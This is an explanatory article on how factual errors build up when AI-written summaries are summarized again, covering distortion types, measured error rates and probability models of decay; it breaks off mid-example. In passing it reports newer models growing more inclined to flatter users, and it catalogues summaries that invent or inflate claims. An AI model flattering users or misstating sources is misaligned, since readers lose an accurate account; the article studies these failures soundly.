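# How errors build up when AI summaries are summarized again

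## What does it mean for errors to compound across summaries?

Errors compound across summaries when each new summary keeps the mistakes of earlier ones and adds its own, so that the last version strays further from the original than a single summary of the same length would. This can happen because an AI summary often becomes the input to another language model, or to a person who quotes it without opening the original document. A sequence in which each model or person receives only the previous version is called a transmission chain, and each reading and rewriting of the text is a step.

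The example below is fictional, but the kinds of changes it shows also occur in real summaries. Ruth Tamblyn, a sleep researcher, publishes a small finding. A model summarizes it, a consultant uses the summary's version of the finding in a report on shift work, and a second model summarizes the report.

| Version | Wording | Changes at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Tamblyn's paper | "Among 84 night-shift nurses at one hospital, those who napped for 20 minutes before driving home reported 18% fewer drowsy moments at the wheel over 12 weeks. Naps may help in this group." | |
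| Step 1: first model's summary | "Ruth Tamblyn found that night-shift nurses who napped for 20 minutes before driving home had 18% fewer drowsy moments at the wheel. Naps may help night-shift workers." | Dropped: the 84 nurses, the single hospital, the 12 weeks. Altered: "reported" became "had". Overgeneralized: nurses became night-shift workers. |
| Step 2: consultant's report | "Research shows that a nap before the drive home makes night-shift workers 18% less drowsy." | Dropped: Tamblyn's name, the word "may", the 20 minutes. Altered: a count of drowsy moments became a degree of drowsiness. Overgeneralized: a past result became a present fact. |
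| Step 3: second model's summary | "Napping before driving cuts accidents by 18%, so employers should provide nap rooms." | Altered: drowsiness became accidents. Overgeneralized: night-shift workers became everyone who drives, and a finding became advice. Invented: the nap rooms. |

The 18% figure stays the same through all three steps, but by the end it measures something Tamblyn never studied. A reader who searched her paper for the number would find it and might think it confirmed the last sentence.

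Faithfulness is the degree to which a text contains only what its source supports. In a chain of summaries, "source" can mean either the text just summarized or the original document. An editor who compares the last sentence with the consultant's report will catch the claims about accidents and nap rooms. But the editor cannot tell from the report that the finding came from 84 nurses at one hospital, because those details were lost at the first step. Only a comparison with Tamblyn's paper shows everything that changed.

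### Kinds of distortion

Researchers classify language model errors in several overlapping ways, as *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) points out. Six kinds of error are enough to describe the chain above.

An omission is source content missing from the later version. Every summary omits things, and most omissions do no harm, but some make the remaining words false. *InFi-Check* (2026), a paper on automated fact-checking, gives an example in which "In France and Italy, he wrote his last work" becomes "In France, he wrote his last work".

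An alteration keeps a piece of content but changes its meaning. *LEMON* (2026), a paper on detecting such errors, gives an example in which an article credited the musician B.B. King with 30 Grammy nominations and a model's summary called him "a 15-time Grammy winner". Alterations can also attribute one speaker's words to another. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), which classifies errors in summaries of conversations between a person and an AI assistant, has a separate category for summaries that swap the two speakers.

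An overgeneralization restates a finding about a limited group or condition as if it held broadly. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they summarized and looked for three forms of overgeneralization. The first is a generic claim about a whole category that leaves out which people were studied. For example, a trial result about patients undergoing hip or knee surgery for osteoarthritis became the statement that one drug "is more effective than aspirin". The second is a shift from past to present tense, as when a trial finding that coffee "did not result in" extra heartbeats became the claim that it "does not significantly increase" them. The third is a shift from description to advice, as when results "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet"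 became a statement that the diet "should be considered". Peters and Chin-Yee judged the summaries against the scope of the original texts, not by whether the broader claims were true. This is the right standard for a summary, since scientists may have kept a claim narrow because their evidence was narrow.

A hedge is a word or phrase that marks a claim as uncertain or limited, such as "may" or "in this sample". Dropping one turns a possibility into a fact. In another pair from *InFi-Check*, a prediction that a year's cinema takings "should still reach" $9 billion becomes a statement that they "reached" it. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, call the general tendency "certainty inflation". Models can also err toward caution. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) gives an example in which OpenAI's GPT-6-astra rewrote a paragraph by Wang and colleagues on summaries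 with unsupported facts. The original put the share of such summaries at 30–50%. The rewrite dropped the figure and added a warning that the evidence did not establish a causal effect, which would make readers think Wang and colleagues were less sure than they were.

A summary loses an attribution when it keeps a claim but drops the person or study behind it. In a test of AI assistants on news questions, 31% of the responses had missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*. In a chain of summaries, this loss does more damage than its size suggests, because a later reader would need the attribution to find the original and correct the other errors.

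An invented detail is content that the source lacks. *LEMON* describes an article that gave only the start and scheduled end of an airport worker's shift. A small model's summary added that the worker "had been working overtime" and "was reportedly exhausted", and that the airline was investigating. An addition counts as invented even if it is true. For example, a correct explanation of DNA replication is still unfaithful to a passage that does not contain it. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) attributes 95% of faithfulness errors in book-length summaries to material from outside the book and 5% to misstatements of what was in it. These figures exclude omissions.

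Careful readers miss many of these errors. *Averaging Bias* (2026) reports that a second check of summaries human annotators had passed as faithful confirmed errors that included unsupported content, substituted names, overstatement and wrong attribution.

### Telling compounding from shortening

An error in the final summary does not prove that errors compounded, because a single model working alone can make the same mistake, such as reporting an award nomination as a win. Tests of single summaries measure how often this happens, but not what the next model does with the result. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), a study of relays between AI agents, argues that findings from a single exchange do not extend to relays, because the outcome of a relay depends mostly on how exactly each step copies what it received.

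Facts lost to shortening can also be mistaken for compounding errors. A 2,000-character abstract will not fit into 64 characters, however many careful people work on it. If the text shrinks at every step of a chain and half the facts are missing at the end, the length limit alone might account for all the missing facts.

A direct summary of the original, written at the same length as the last version in the chain, serves as a control. Both texts lose information because space is limited, but only one was made by summarizing earlier summaries, so the difference between them is the part that the chain caused. Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019) used this comparison in an experiment with human writers, reported in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*. Online workers shortened 16 abstracts from a medical journal in five steps, from about 2,000 characters to 1,000, 500, 250, 125 and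 finally 64. Each abstract started eight chains, and other workers wrote eight direct summaries of it at each of the five lengths. The researchers called the loss from limited space the "summary effect" and the extra loss in the chains the "telephone effect", after the children's game.

The chained summaries gave the study's conclusion correctly about 25 percentage points less often than direct summaries of the same length. One of the real chains began with an abstract on coffee and mortality. Coffee drinkers had died at a higher rate, but the association reversed once the researchers accounted for smoking and other factors. This qualification became less clear as the summaries got shorter, and the final summary contradicted the paper.

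Horta Ribeiro and colleagues rejected a simpler design in which each worker would rephrase the text at constant length. That would have removed shortening from the experiment, but a worker could then have copied the input word for word, and the telephone effect would have vanished along with the summary effect. Another merit of their comparison is that it can favor the chain, since a clear 500-character text is easier to condense than a page of medical jargon. When the previous worker had written the best summary of the set, the next summary kept most kinds of facts, though not the conclusion, at least as well as a direct summary did.

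Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, applied the same logic to current AI agents, that is, models that act in a series of moves toward a goal. Liu wrote 56 small text games with hidden rules. In the basic chain, eight agents played one round each and left the next agent a note of at most 300 characters. Scores ran from 0 to 5, and a single agent that played all eight rounds with its full history did better than the chain. Further versions of the chain located the gap on the ten games where each model lost most:

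- When each new agent received the complete record of earlier rounds, it did about as well as the single agent or slightly better. The change of agent cost nothing.
- When the agent received a 300-character note whose writer had read the complete record, the score fell by 0.72 to 0.92. This is the price of shortening once.
- When the writer had only the previous note and one round of play, the score fell by a further 1.82 for OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol and 1.08 for gpt-6-astra. This is the price of summarizing summaries.

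For a weaker model, the two losses were about equal. Liu chose those ten games because the loss was large there. The effect is smaller over all 56 games, where, for gpt-6.1-sol, notes written from the full record regained 0.39 of the 0.64 points that the chain had lost. The games also measure something slightly different from distortion, since many of the missing rules had never been in any note because no agent had yet seen enough to work them out. Still, the last two versions had the same length limit, so length cannot explain the difference between them.

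Without the control, even a careful measurement is hard to interpret. Ghafouri and Ferrara passed a 195-word news article through 100 steps of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash and found that, on average, 8.8 of 26 tracked details remained. But the text had shrunk to about 50 words. A direct 50-word summary would also have lost many of the details, and comparing the final text with the original article does not show how many.

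### How AI text reaches another AI

Liu's chain is an example of relaying, in which one model writes a message for the next. Relaying is routine in systems that divide work among several agents. *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide for software developers by the AI company Anthropic, describes a customer-support agent that sends a helper to look up an order. The helper reads more than 2,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) of order history and returns the 50 to 100 that the main agent needs. The guide also warns that agents that split a job into planning, coding and testing end up in a "telephone game" in which each handoff degrades the message. The warning is based on the company's experience with such systems, and the guide includes no measurements of the degradation.

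In repeated editing, a whole document goes through a model several times. An office worker might ask a chatbot to polish a draft, then make it more formal, then adapt it for another department. The text may stay the same length, and then shortening causes few of the errors and alterations like those in the GPT-6-astra rewrite matter most.

Errors can also compound when a single agent repeatedly summarizes its own notes. When the record of a long task grows too large for a model to take in at once, many systems replace it with a shorter summary (compaction), and later summaries build on earlier ones. Assistants that remember a user between conversations often work in a similar way. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) follows one such memory, kept by the model gpt-6-luna, in which an early entry recorded the user's loyalty to a skincare brand. By session 30, the summary had grown to 1,255 words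 and the entry had moved to word 1,164. The next rewrites exceeded the word limit and the system cut them from the end, so the brand was gone by session 35 even though the model had not misread anything. At session 50, the only remaining line about skincare concerned the user's niece.

Search brings in web pages, some of which a model wrote. For example, when a person asks an assistant about the day's news, the assistant condenses several articles into one answer. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025) cites a survey in which 7% of people who follow news online, and 15% of those under 25, used AI assistants to do so. This route has an advantage over the others because the original article is often still online.

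Training data is the slowest route for errors to pass between models. When a developer collects web pages to train a new model, the collection includes answers that people copied from older chatbots. Over generations of such training, models can lose variety and accuracy, which researchers call model collapse, even though no particular message passes from one model to the next.

### Why a model adds what the source lacks

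A language model writes a summary one token at a time. At each step, it uses the instruction, the source text and the summary so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token, then selects one and adds it to the summary. Extractive summaries copy sentences from the source, but chatbots usually write abstractive summaries, which restate the source in new words. Ordinary generation has no separate stage that checks each new statement against the source.

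A token can therefore be probable because the source supports it or because it is the kind of thing that usually comes next in the model's training data. In most sentences, both reasons favor the same token. The story of the airport worker was an exception. Exhaustion, overtime and an investigation are all common in news reports about mistakes at work, but none of them was in the article.

*MaxIM* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that this gets worse when a summary has more room than the answer needs. Suppose developers train a summarizer and reward it only for how well its summary lets a reader predict some answer, Y. The information in that answer is H(Y), while a summary of K tokens from a vocabulary V can carry up to K log |V|. If H(Y) is much smaller, many summaries predict the answer equally well, and the reward does not favor the ones that keep to the source. This training also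 keeps the model close to its earlier habits, so it fills the remaining space with fluent, likely text that fits the answer. The argument covers one kind of reward and does not measure how much any particular product invents.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training on human ratings may also teach models to write broad claims, because evaluators prefer confident and widely applicable answers. They did not test this explanation.

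A model can also replace facts in its input with what it learned in training. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) gave models lists of facts to turn into sentences, some of them deliberately false. One list dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, but Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the true year. Such cases were rare, and current models mostly write what the input supports. On a five-point scale of faithfulness, outputs from false inputs scored only 0.05 lower than outputs from true ones, and the two largest models averaged at least 4.9 overall.

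That strength also carries errors forward, because an invented clause reaches the next model in the same form as a sourced one. In Liu's games, late notes misstated only about one in twenty of the tracked facts. But when a note contained an error, gpt-6.1-sol repeated it in the next note 60% of the time and corrected it 16% of the time, while gpt-6-astra repeated it 49% of the time and corrected it 20% of the time, even though each writer had just played a round of its own.

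## How often does a single AI summary go wrong?

When an AI summarizes a text once, studies have found anything from about one unsupported claim in twenty to overstatement in most of a model's summaries. Much of this spread arises because some researchers counted claims and others counted whole texts, and a text with thirteen claims has thirteen chances to contain an error. The model and the wording of the request also made large differences.

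### Checking a summary claim by claim

A common way to measure faithfulness is to split a summary into small claims and check each one against the source. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) did this for the AI answers above Google's search results. A model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, first split each answer into single-fact statements, replacing pronouns with names so that each statement made sense on its own. It then compared each statement with the full text of the pages the answer cited and assigned the statement one of five labels.

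| Label | Meaning | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page says this directly. | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*. |
| Vague | The pages support the claim only loosely. | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m. (A page gave this time for the 2025 ceremony.) |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree. | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* dates from 2024. (Another page has 2023.) |
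| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim. | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon. (The page describes a flyby.) |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions the claim. | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS. |

The last label marks a claim that the model added and the sources lack, not an omission in the usual sense. Xu and colleagues counted the first two labels as supported and the other three as unsupported.

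Two people then checked the model's work. In 100 answers, only 24 of the 1,379 extracted claims were faulty, but the model missed another 273 facts, about a sixth of the total. They also reviewed 100 of its verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. The other two were too generous.

Judging models do not always perform so well. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7's score as a judge varied between 0.67 and 0.76 out of 1, depending on its instructions and the set of texts. Gemma-2-9B, a much smaller model, scored as low as 0.38. One remedy is to show the judge other summaries of the same source in which people have marked the errors. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that such examples substantially improve automatic checking. But marking those errors is slow when the source is long. *Rethinking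 Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* gives this as one reason why few tests of judges use long documents, even though those are the documents people most need summarized.

Checking claims one by one also misses whatever the summary left out. Sim, Eiger and Kohno asked two consumer AI systems for neutral summaries of two nearly identical 25-second animations in which a car hits a pedestrian. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), 19 of the 20 summaries did not mention the collision. A hospital tool both invented clinical details and ignored the vast majority of patients' records, according to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026). The 12% in the headline covers only the inventions.

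### Summaries of scientific papers

Peters and Chin-Yee used 200 abstracts, half from general science journals and half from medical ones, and 100 full medical articles to study overgeneralization. They counted whole texts, classing each as "generalized" if its conclusions included a generic claim, a present-tense claim or a piece of advice, and as "restricted" otherwise.

Scientists write broad conclusions too, and 108 of the 200 original abstracts contained one. The number of broad summaries therefore means little without subtracting the number of broad originals, which was 20 among the 100 medical abstracts. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries were broad when Peters and Chin-Yee only asked for a summary, and when they also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

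| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Claude 2 generalized no more broadly than the scientists did, while LLaMA 3.3 70B made a broad claim in nearly every summary. The opposite error, narrowing a broad conclusion, was much rarer in the newer models, affecting 2 to 5 of every 100 summaries when the request was plain.

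Across the models, asking for accuracy raised the odds of a broad conclusion by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The odds are the number of broad summaries divided by the number of restricted ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception and became more careful. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the word "inaccuracies" may have prompted the very errors it warned against, as telling someone not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this. Asking models to work step by step made no significant difference overall.

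Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, helped more. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Developers can change this setting, but most people who use a chatbot through its website cannot.

To compare models with people, Peters and Chin-Yee used *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts summarize new research for other experts. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the original articles. Summaries of the same articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had 4.85 times the odds of a broad conclusion compared with the experts' summaries. Careful people can therefore summarize these papers without broadening their conclusions, but the average human summary may not be better than a model's, because specialists writing for colleagues have less reason to exaggerate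 than, for example, university press officers.

### Answers built from search results

The two largest recent studies tested systems that search for their own sources, so their error rates include search errors, such as relying on an old page, as well as summarizing errors. Neither rate directly measures how often a model makes mistakes when it is given one text to summarize.

The first study is the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a joint project with the BBC. In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity more than 3,000 news questions. The main results cover 2,709 answers to a shared set of 30 questions. The journalists rated each answer on its accuracy, sourcing, context and separation of opinion from fact, and on whether it wrongly attributed opinions to their own organization.

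They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers and an issue of some size in 81%. An answer with a significant issue was not necessarily false. Sourcing was the most common problem, and the 31% of answers with faulty attributions include some that gave no source. Significant accuracy issues affected 20% of the answers. Gemini raised the average, because 76% of its answers had a significant issue, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants.

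Some errors clearly came from out-of-date information. In late May 2025, three of the assistants named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April. Copilot's answer even gave the date of his death. Other errors came from rewording and could occur in any summary. The BBC had quoted a union leader as saying that her members "can't afford to have savage pay cuts" of up to £8,000. Perplexity wrote, in quotation marks, that they "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions" of that size. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations.

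The reviewers worked for the broadcasters whose reporting the assistants used, and the EBU uses the results to argue for stronger control over that reporting. Both therefore have an interest in the outcome, but the individual examples are easy to check against the published articles.

In the second study, Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches between March 13 and April 21, 2026, and Google produced an AI Overview for 7,583 of them. Of the 98,020 claims they could check, 11.0%, or about one in nine, lacked support in the cited pages. The cited pages didn't mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and disagreed with each other on 1.4%. Counting claims with only "vague" support as unsupported would have raised the total to 15.4%.

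The true rate may also be lower than 11%. Xu and colleagues did not collect pages from social media and video sites, and more than half of the unsupported claims were in answers that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather searches also inflated the count, because the forecast on a cited page had often changed by the time the researchers saved it.

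The errors clustered in certain answers. The average overview contained about 13 claims. If each claim had an independent 11% chance of being unsupported, only about 22% of overviews of that length would have been free of errors, but 42% were. In 205 overviews, fewer than half the claims had support. Health answers did best, with support for 95% of their claims. Overall, though, Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the cited sites was largely unrelated to how faithfully the answers represented them.

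### Do better models solve the problem?

Some evidence shows clear progress. The BBC ran a smaller version of the news test in December 2024, and the EBU compares it with the BBC's part of the 2025 study. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. Significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, and failures to separate opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%. Premium products don't explain the gain, since the first round used paid versions of three of the four assistants and the second used free ones. ChatGPT ran on the same model, GPT-4o, in both rounds, and its accuracy did not improve.

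Google's overviews also compare well with older systems. Xu and colleagues cite earlier evaluations in which 50% to 90% of the statements by models with web access lacked full support in their sources. The gap is wide, although those evaluations used different questions and standards.

Some faults can disappear quickly. Gubailovsky reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (2026) that Stanford researchers revisited 50 widely cited observations about language models, published between 2022 and 2025, by repeating the original prompts on twenty models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the behaviors had practically vanished in the newer models, after about 16 months on average. The newest models almost never cited works that do not exist, but three faults had grown stronger, including the tendency to flatter the user. An invented reference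 is easier to detect than a finding about one group of patients that has been extended to all patients, so progress on invented references does not guarantee progress on overgeneralized findings.

Some tests have also become too easy for the best models. The company Vectara ranks models by how often their summaries contain material that the source does not support. The best models had bunched together at the top of its old ranking, so it expanded the test from 1,000 articles to more than 7,700 and added longer and more complex ones, according to Plushcap's *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard*. The bunching is a sign that models have improved at summarizing short, simple articles, but it is much weaker evidence of how well they summarize a long contract or a clinical trial.

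Newer models often overgeneralized more. In the table above, the number of broad summaries rises from 51 for LLaMA 2 to 89 for LLaMA 3.3, and from 50 for GPT-4 Turbo to 65 for ChatGPT-4o, before falling to 41 for ChatGPT-4.5. Peters and Chin-Yee describe Claude as consistently faithful because none of its three versions differed significantly from the original abstracts. But Claude's count of broad summaries also rose, from 19 to 31 to 40, and a larger sample might have shown a significant difference for the latest version. Peters and Chin-Yee collected the last summaries in March 2025, and developers have since replaced all of these models.

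A later study suggests that the cause may persist. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compared how laypeople, scientists and models rated scientific conclusions, including generic ones. The models rated them higher than either group of people did. When asked about wording, ChatGPT-5 preferred generic statements for reporting science, while people clearly disliked them. The study measured judgments of sentences, not errors in summaries, but a model that rates broad claims as more credible may be less likely to avoid writing them.

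Larger models can also lose details that smaller ones keep, at least in one form of compression. In the experiments in *When Less is More* (2026), one model compressed a text into "memory tokens", which are lists of numbers rather than words, and a second model tried to reconstruct the text from them. The text had 4, 16 or 64 times as many tokens as the compressed version. The researchers varied the first model's size from 0.6 billion to 90 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and asked questions about the reconstructed texts.

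At the lowest compression rate, the largest models reproduced the wording best. The overlap with the original was 0.97 for a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and 0.94 for one with 4 billion. But the larger model preserved exact relations less well. On questions about who did what to whom, or which noun a qualifier belonged to, its accuracy was 0.69, compared with 0.83 for the smaller model. The largest LLaMA model scored 0.64 on these questions, compared with 0.82 for one with 3 billion parameters. A typical error turned "Alice hit Bob" into "Bob hit Alice". The large models also replaced unusual facts with familiar ones, such as by turning a white strawberry red.

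The researchers explain this by measuring how firmly the memory tokens Z determine each next word of the original. At position t, they calculated the entropy

H<sub>t</sub>(Z) = −Σ<sub>v</sub> P(v | x<sub><t</sub>, Z) log P(v | x<sub><t</sub>, Z),

where v runs over all possible next tokens and x<sub><t</sub> is the original text up to that point. The value is low when one token is almost certain and high when several remain plausible. It was higher for large models than for medium-sized ones, and higher values went with more errors about relations. The large models' memory seems to have kept the topic while leaving more than one version of the sentence possible.

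This result is only indirect evidence about summaries. The next reader can interpret a written summary without a specially trained decoder. The researchers also counted any change to the original wording as a loss, whereas a summary is supposed to paraphrase. When Kochelka and colleagues had models write ordinary sentences from false facts, the two largest models followed their input almost perfectly.

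The result shows why a general similarity score is a poor test of faithfulness. For the five sizes of Qwen3 model at the lowest compression rate, a standard score for similarity in meaning stayed between 0.995 and 0.998, even as accuracy on relations fell by 14 percentage points.

The closest evidence for models released in the second half of 2026 comes from Liu's game-playing agents, whose late notes misstated about one fact in twenty. Those notes were short and described simple games, so the rate for a long scientific paper could be quite different.

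## How fast should errors build up along a chain?

If every step of a chain loses the same share of the facts it receives, the losses compound. A model that keeps 95% of the facts each time leaves about 60% after ten steps. Errors in real chains can build up faster or slower than this, because some facts are much harder to lose than others, some errors cancel, and a few bad steps can cause most of the errors. When one model performs every step, its errors can also be biased in the same direction, so the text drifts toward what that model usually writes.

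### A constant rate of loss

Let s be the probability that a fact that is correct in one version is still correct in the next. If s is the same at every step and the steps are independent, the survival rate after n steps is s<sup>n</sup>. For s = 0.95, this is 77% after five steps, 60% after ten and 36% after 20. Half the facts are lost after 13 or 14 steps. With s = 0.99, that takes 69 steps, so reducing the loss per step from 5% to 1% lets a chain run about five times as long before losing the same share of facts.

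A whole text is less likely than a single fact to survive intact. If a text contains ten facts, each with s = 0.95, the probability that all ten survive is 60% after one step and 8% after five.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace did this calculation for human witnesses in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), which grew out of a 1795 lecture. Twenty people pass a report from one to the next, and each is reliable nine times out of ten. The probability that the report is still right at the end is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or less than one in eight. Laplace compared this to the way a fairly small number of glass panes can hide an object that is distinct through one pane. He thought that many events historians regarded as certain would look doubtful under this test.

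The formula's results are only as accurate as the value of s. Laplace also describes the mathematician Craig's attempt to calculate when the evidence for Christianity would stop being probable. Craig arrived at a precise figure, 1,454 years after he was writing, but Laplace considered his analysis faulty.

### Errors that cancel

Some claims have only two possible versions, such as whether a drug worked. If one step reverses such a claim, a later step can reverse it back by accident. Suppose each step relays what it received correctly with probability p and otherwise reverses it, and let y<sub>n</sub> be the probability that the claim is right after n steps. The next version is right if the claim was right and the step relayed it correctly, or if the claim was wrong and the step reversed it:

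y<sub>n+1</sub> = p y<sub>n</sub> + (1 − p)(1 − y<sub>n</sub>)

Subtracting ½ from both sides gives

y<sub>n+1</sub> − ½ = (2p − 1)(y<sub>n</sub> − ½)

so the distance from ½ shrinks by the factor 2p − 1 at every step. The source is right by definition, which means y<sub>0</sub> = 1 and

y<sub>n</sub> = (1 + (2p − 1)<sup>n</sup>) / 2

For p = 0.95 and n = 10, the final summary states the claim correctly in about 67% of chains. In 60% of chains no step reverses the claim, and in another 7% the reversals cancel out. After 20 steps the figure falls to 56%, and with more steps it approaches 50%, which is no better than guessing.

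Laplace, in *On the Probability of Testimonies*, a chapter of his main treatise on probability, solved the problem for any number of alternatives. Someone draws one ticket from an urn that holds m numbered tickets, and a chain of witnesses passes on the number. A witness who gets it wrong picks one of the other numbers at random. If all the witnesses are equally reliable, the probability that the last one names the right ticket is

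y<sub>n</sub> = 1/m + ((m − 1)/m) × ((mp − 1)/(m − 1))<sup>n</sup>

With two tickets, this is the yes-or-no formula. With a very large number of tickets, nobody names the right one by accident, so the result is p<sup>n</sup>, the constant-rate formula. A figure such as "18% fewer drowsy moments" has many possible wrong values, so it follows the second formula. With any number of tickets, the probability falls toward 1/m, its value before anyone testified.

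Laplace noted that wrong answers are not really random, because people more easily confuse tickets that look alike. Treating errors as random is a serious limitation for language models, since their errors often favor familiar content. For example, a large model changed a white strawberry to a red one.

### Why losses can level off

A news story contains some facts that almost every summary keeps, such as who won an election, and many that summaries easily drop. If 30% of the facts in a text each survive a step with probability 0.999 and the other 70% with probability 0.8, the expected share of facts left after n steps is 0.3 × 0.999<sup>n</sup> + 0.7 × 0.8<sup>n</sup>.

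| Steps | All facts at s = 0.95 | Yes-or-no claim at p = 0.95 | Mixed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 86% |
| 5 | 77% | 80% | 53% |
| 10 | 60% | 67% | 37% |
| 20 | 36% | 56% | 30% |
| 50 | 8% | 50% | 29% |

The mixed text loses almost half its facts in the first five steps and almost none after about step 20. The losses level off because the fragile facts have run out, and this would happen even if the model had not become more careful and the text had not reached a special stable form.

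Mixed content also makes it risky to predict a long chain from a single step. The mixed text keeps 86% of its facts at the first step. If that rate stayed constant, only 5% would remain after 20 steps, but the text actually keeps 30%. Measuring only late steps would instead underestimate the total loss, because most of it happens earlier.

The share of details left at the end of a chain tells us little about how quickly they were lost along the way. Ghafouri and Ferrara's news article still had 34% of its tracked details after 100 steps. Losing a constant 1.1% of the remaining details at each step would produce that result, and so would a mixture much like the one in the table. At step 20, however, the constant loss would leave about 80% of the details, while the mixture would leave about a third.

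### Rare large failures

A smooth average can also hide sudden losses. Suppose 95% of steps are perfect, but the other 5% lose half of the remaining facts. An average step then keeps 97.5% of the facts. After ten steps, chains have kept 78% of their facts on average, but no single chain has kept exactly that share. About 60% of the chains have lost nothing, 32% have lost half their facts, and the other 9% have lost three quarters or more. The skincare brand that vanished from an assistant's memory was this kind of sudden loss.

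Damage is easier to find with spot checks when it is spread across all the steps in a chain than when it comes from a few. If every step does a little damage, a careful look at any one of them will probably reveal some. But if only one step in 20 does damage, someone who checks ten steps at random has a 60% chance of finding nothing wrong.

### What later steps can recover

A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, limits what a later step can repair. Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If a source S reaches the second version V<sub>2</sub> only through the first version V<sub>1</sub>, then

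I(S; V<sub>2</sub>) ≤ I(S; V<sub>1</sub>)

Rewriting a message cannot add information about its source, so no later model, however good, could have recovered the figure of 84 nurses in the fictional chain about naps. Majumdar (2026) proves a version of this rule, known as the data processing inequality, for language models in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*. It holds for models of every size and design, and for anything a later step computes from the output, such as another summary.

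Information can be lost much faster than accuracy. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely at the start, so the answer carries one bit of information. With p = 0.95, the claim is still right 67% of the time after ten steps, compared with 50% for a guess, but it carries only 0.09 bits about the source.

The inequality allows a step to lose nothing, as an exact copy does. *MaxIM* reaches a similar conclusion about a running summary with a length limit. A relevant detail that drops out is lost permanently unless the system encounters it again, but no loss accumulates if the limit leaves room for everything relevant.

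The inequality also doesn't measure whether a text is correct. A step that reversed every yes-or-no claim would preserve all the information, since a reader who knew about the reversal could undo it, yet every claim would be wrong. A later step can also make a muddled text clearer without adding any information about the source.

The limit applies only when all the model's information about the original comes from the previous version. A model that opens the original document can restore what earlier steps dropped, and Majumdar shows that retrieval and other added context can raise the limit. Training can also supply well-known facts, as when Llama 4 Scout corrected the false date of the Battle of White Mountain, but it is of little help with a new study of 84 nurses.

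### Drift toward defaults

Random errors would scatter different chains in different directions, but a separate line of theory explains why chains might end up in similar places. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analyzed iterated learning, in which each person learns a language from sentences that the previous learner produced.

In their model, each learner receives some data d, chooses a hypothesis h about the language behind them, and uses it to produce data for the next learner. All learners share a prior P(h), the probability they assign to each hypothesis before seeing any data. Griffiths and Kalish describe the prior less as a belief than as a measure of how much evidence a learner needs before adopting a hypothesis. After seeing the data, the learner calculates the posterior, or updated probability, with Bayes' rule:

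P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d)

Suppose each learner samples from the posterior, so that a hypothesis with a posterior of 70% is the one chosen 70% of the time. Griffiths and Kalish prove that the chain then converges to the prior. The main step is short. If the previous learner's hypothesis follows the prior, the data d appear with their overall probability P(d), and the next learner chooses h with probability

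Σ<sub>d</sub> P(h | d) P(d) = Σ<sub>d</sub> P(d | h) P(h) = P(h)

because the probabilities of all possible data under h add up to 1. A chain that has reached the prior therefore stays there. It also gets there from any starting point, as long as learners can move between all the hypotheses and do not switch back and forth in a fixed cycle.

Griffiths and Kalish illustrate this with two languages, A and B, that apply the same word to different objects. The languages agree about half of all objects. Each learner sees one object and whether the speaker used the word for it, and speakers make a mistake 5% of the time. The prior is 60% for A and 40% for B. There are three possibilities:

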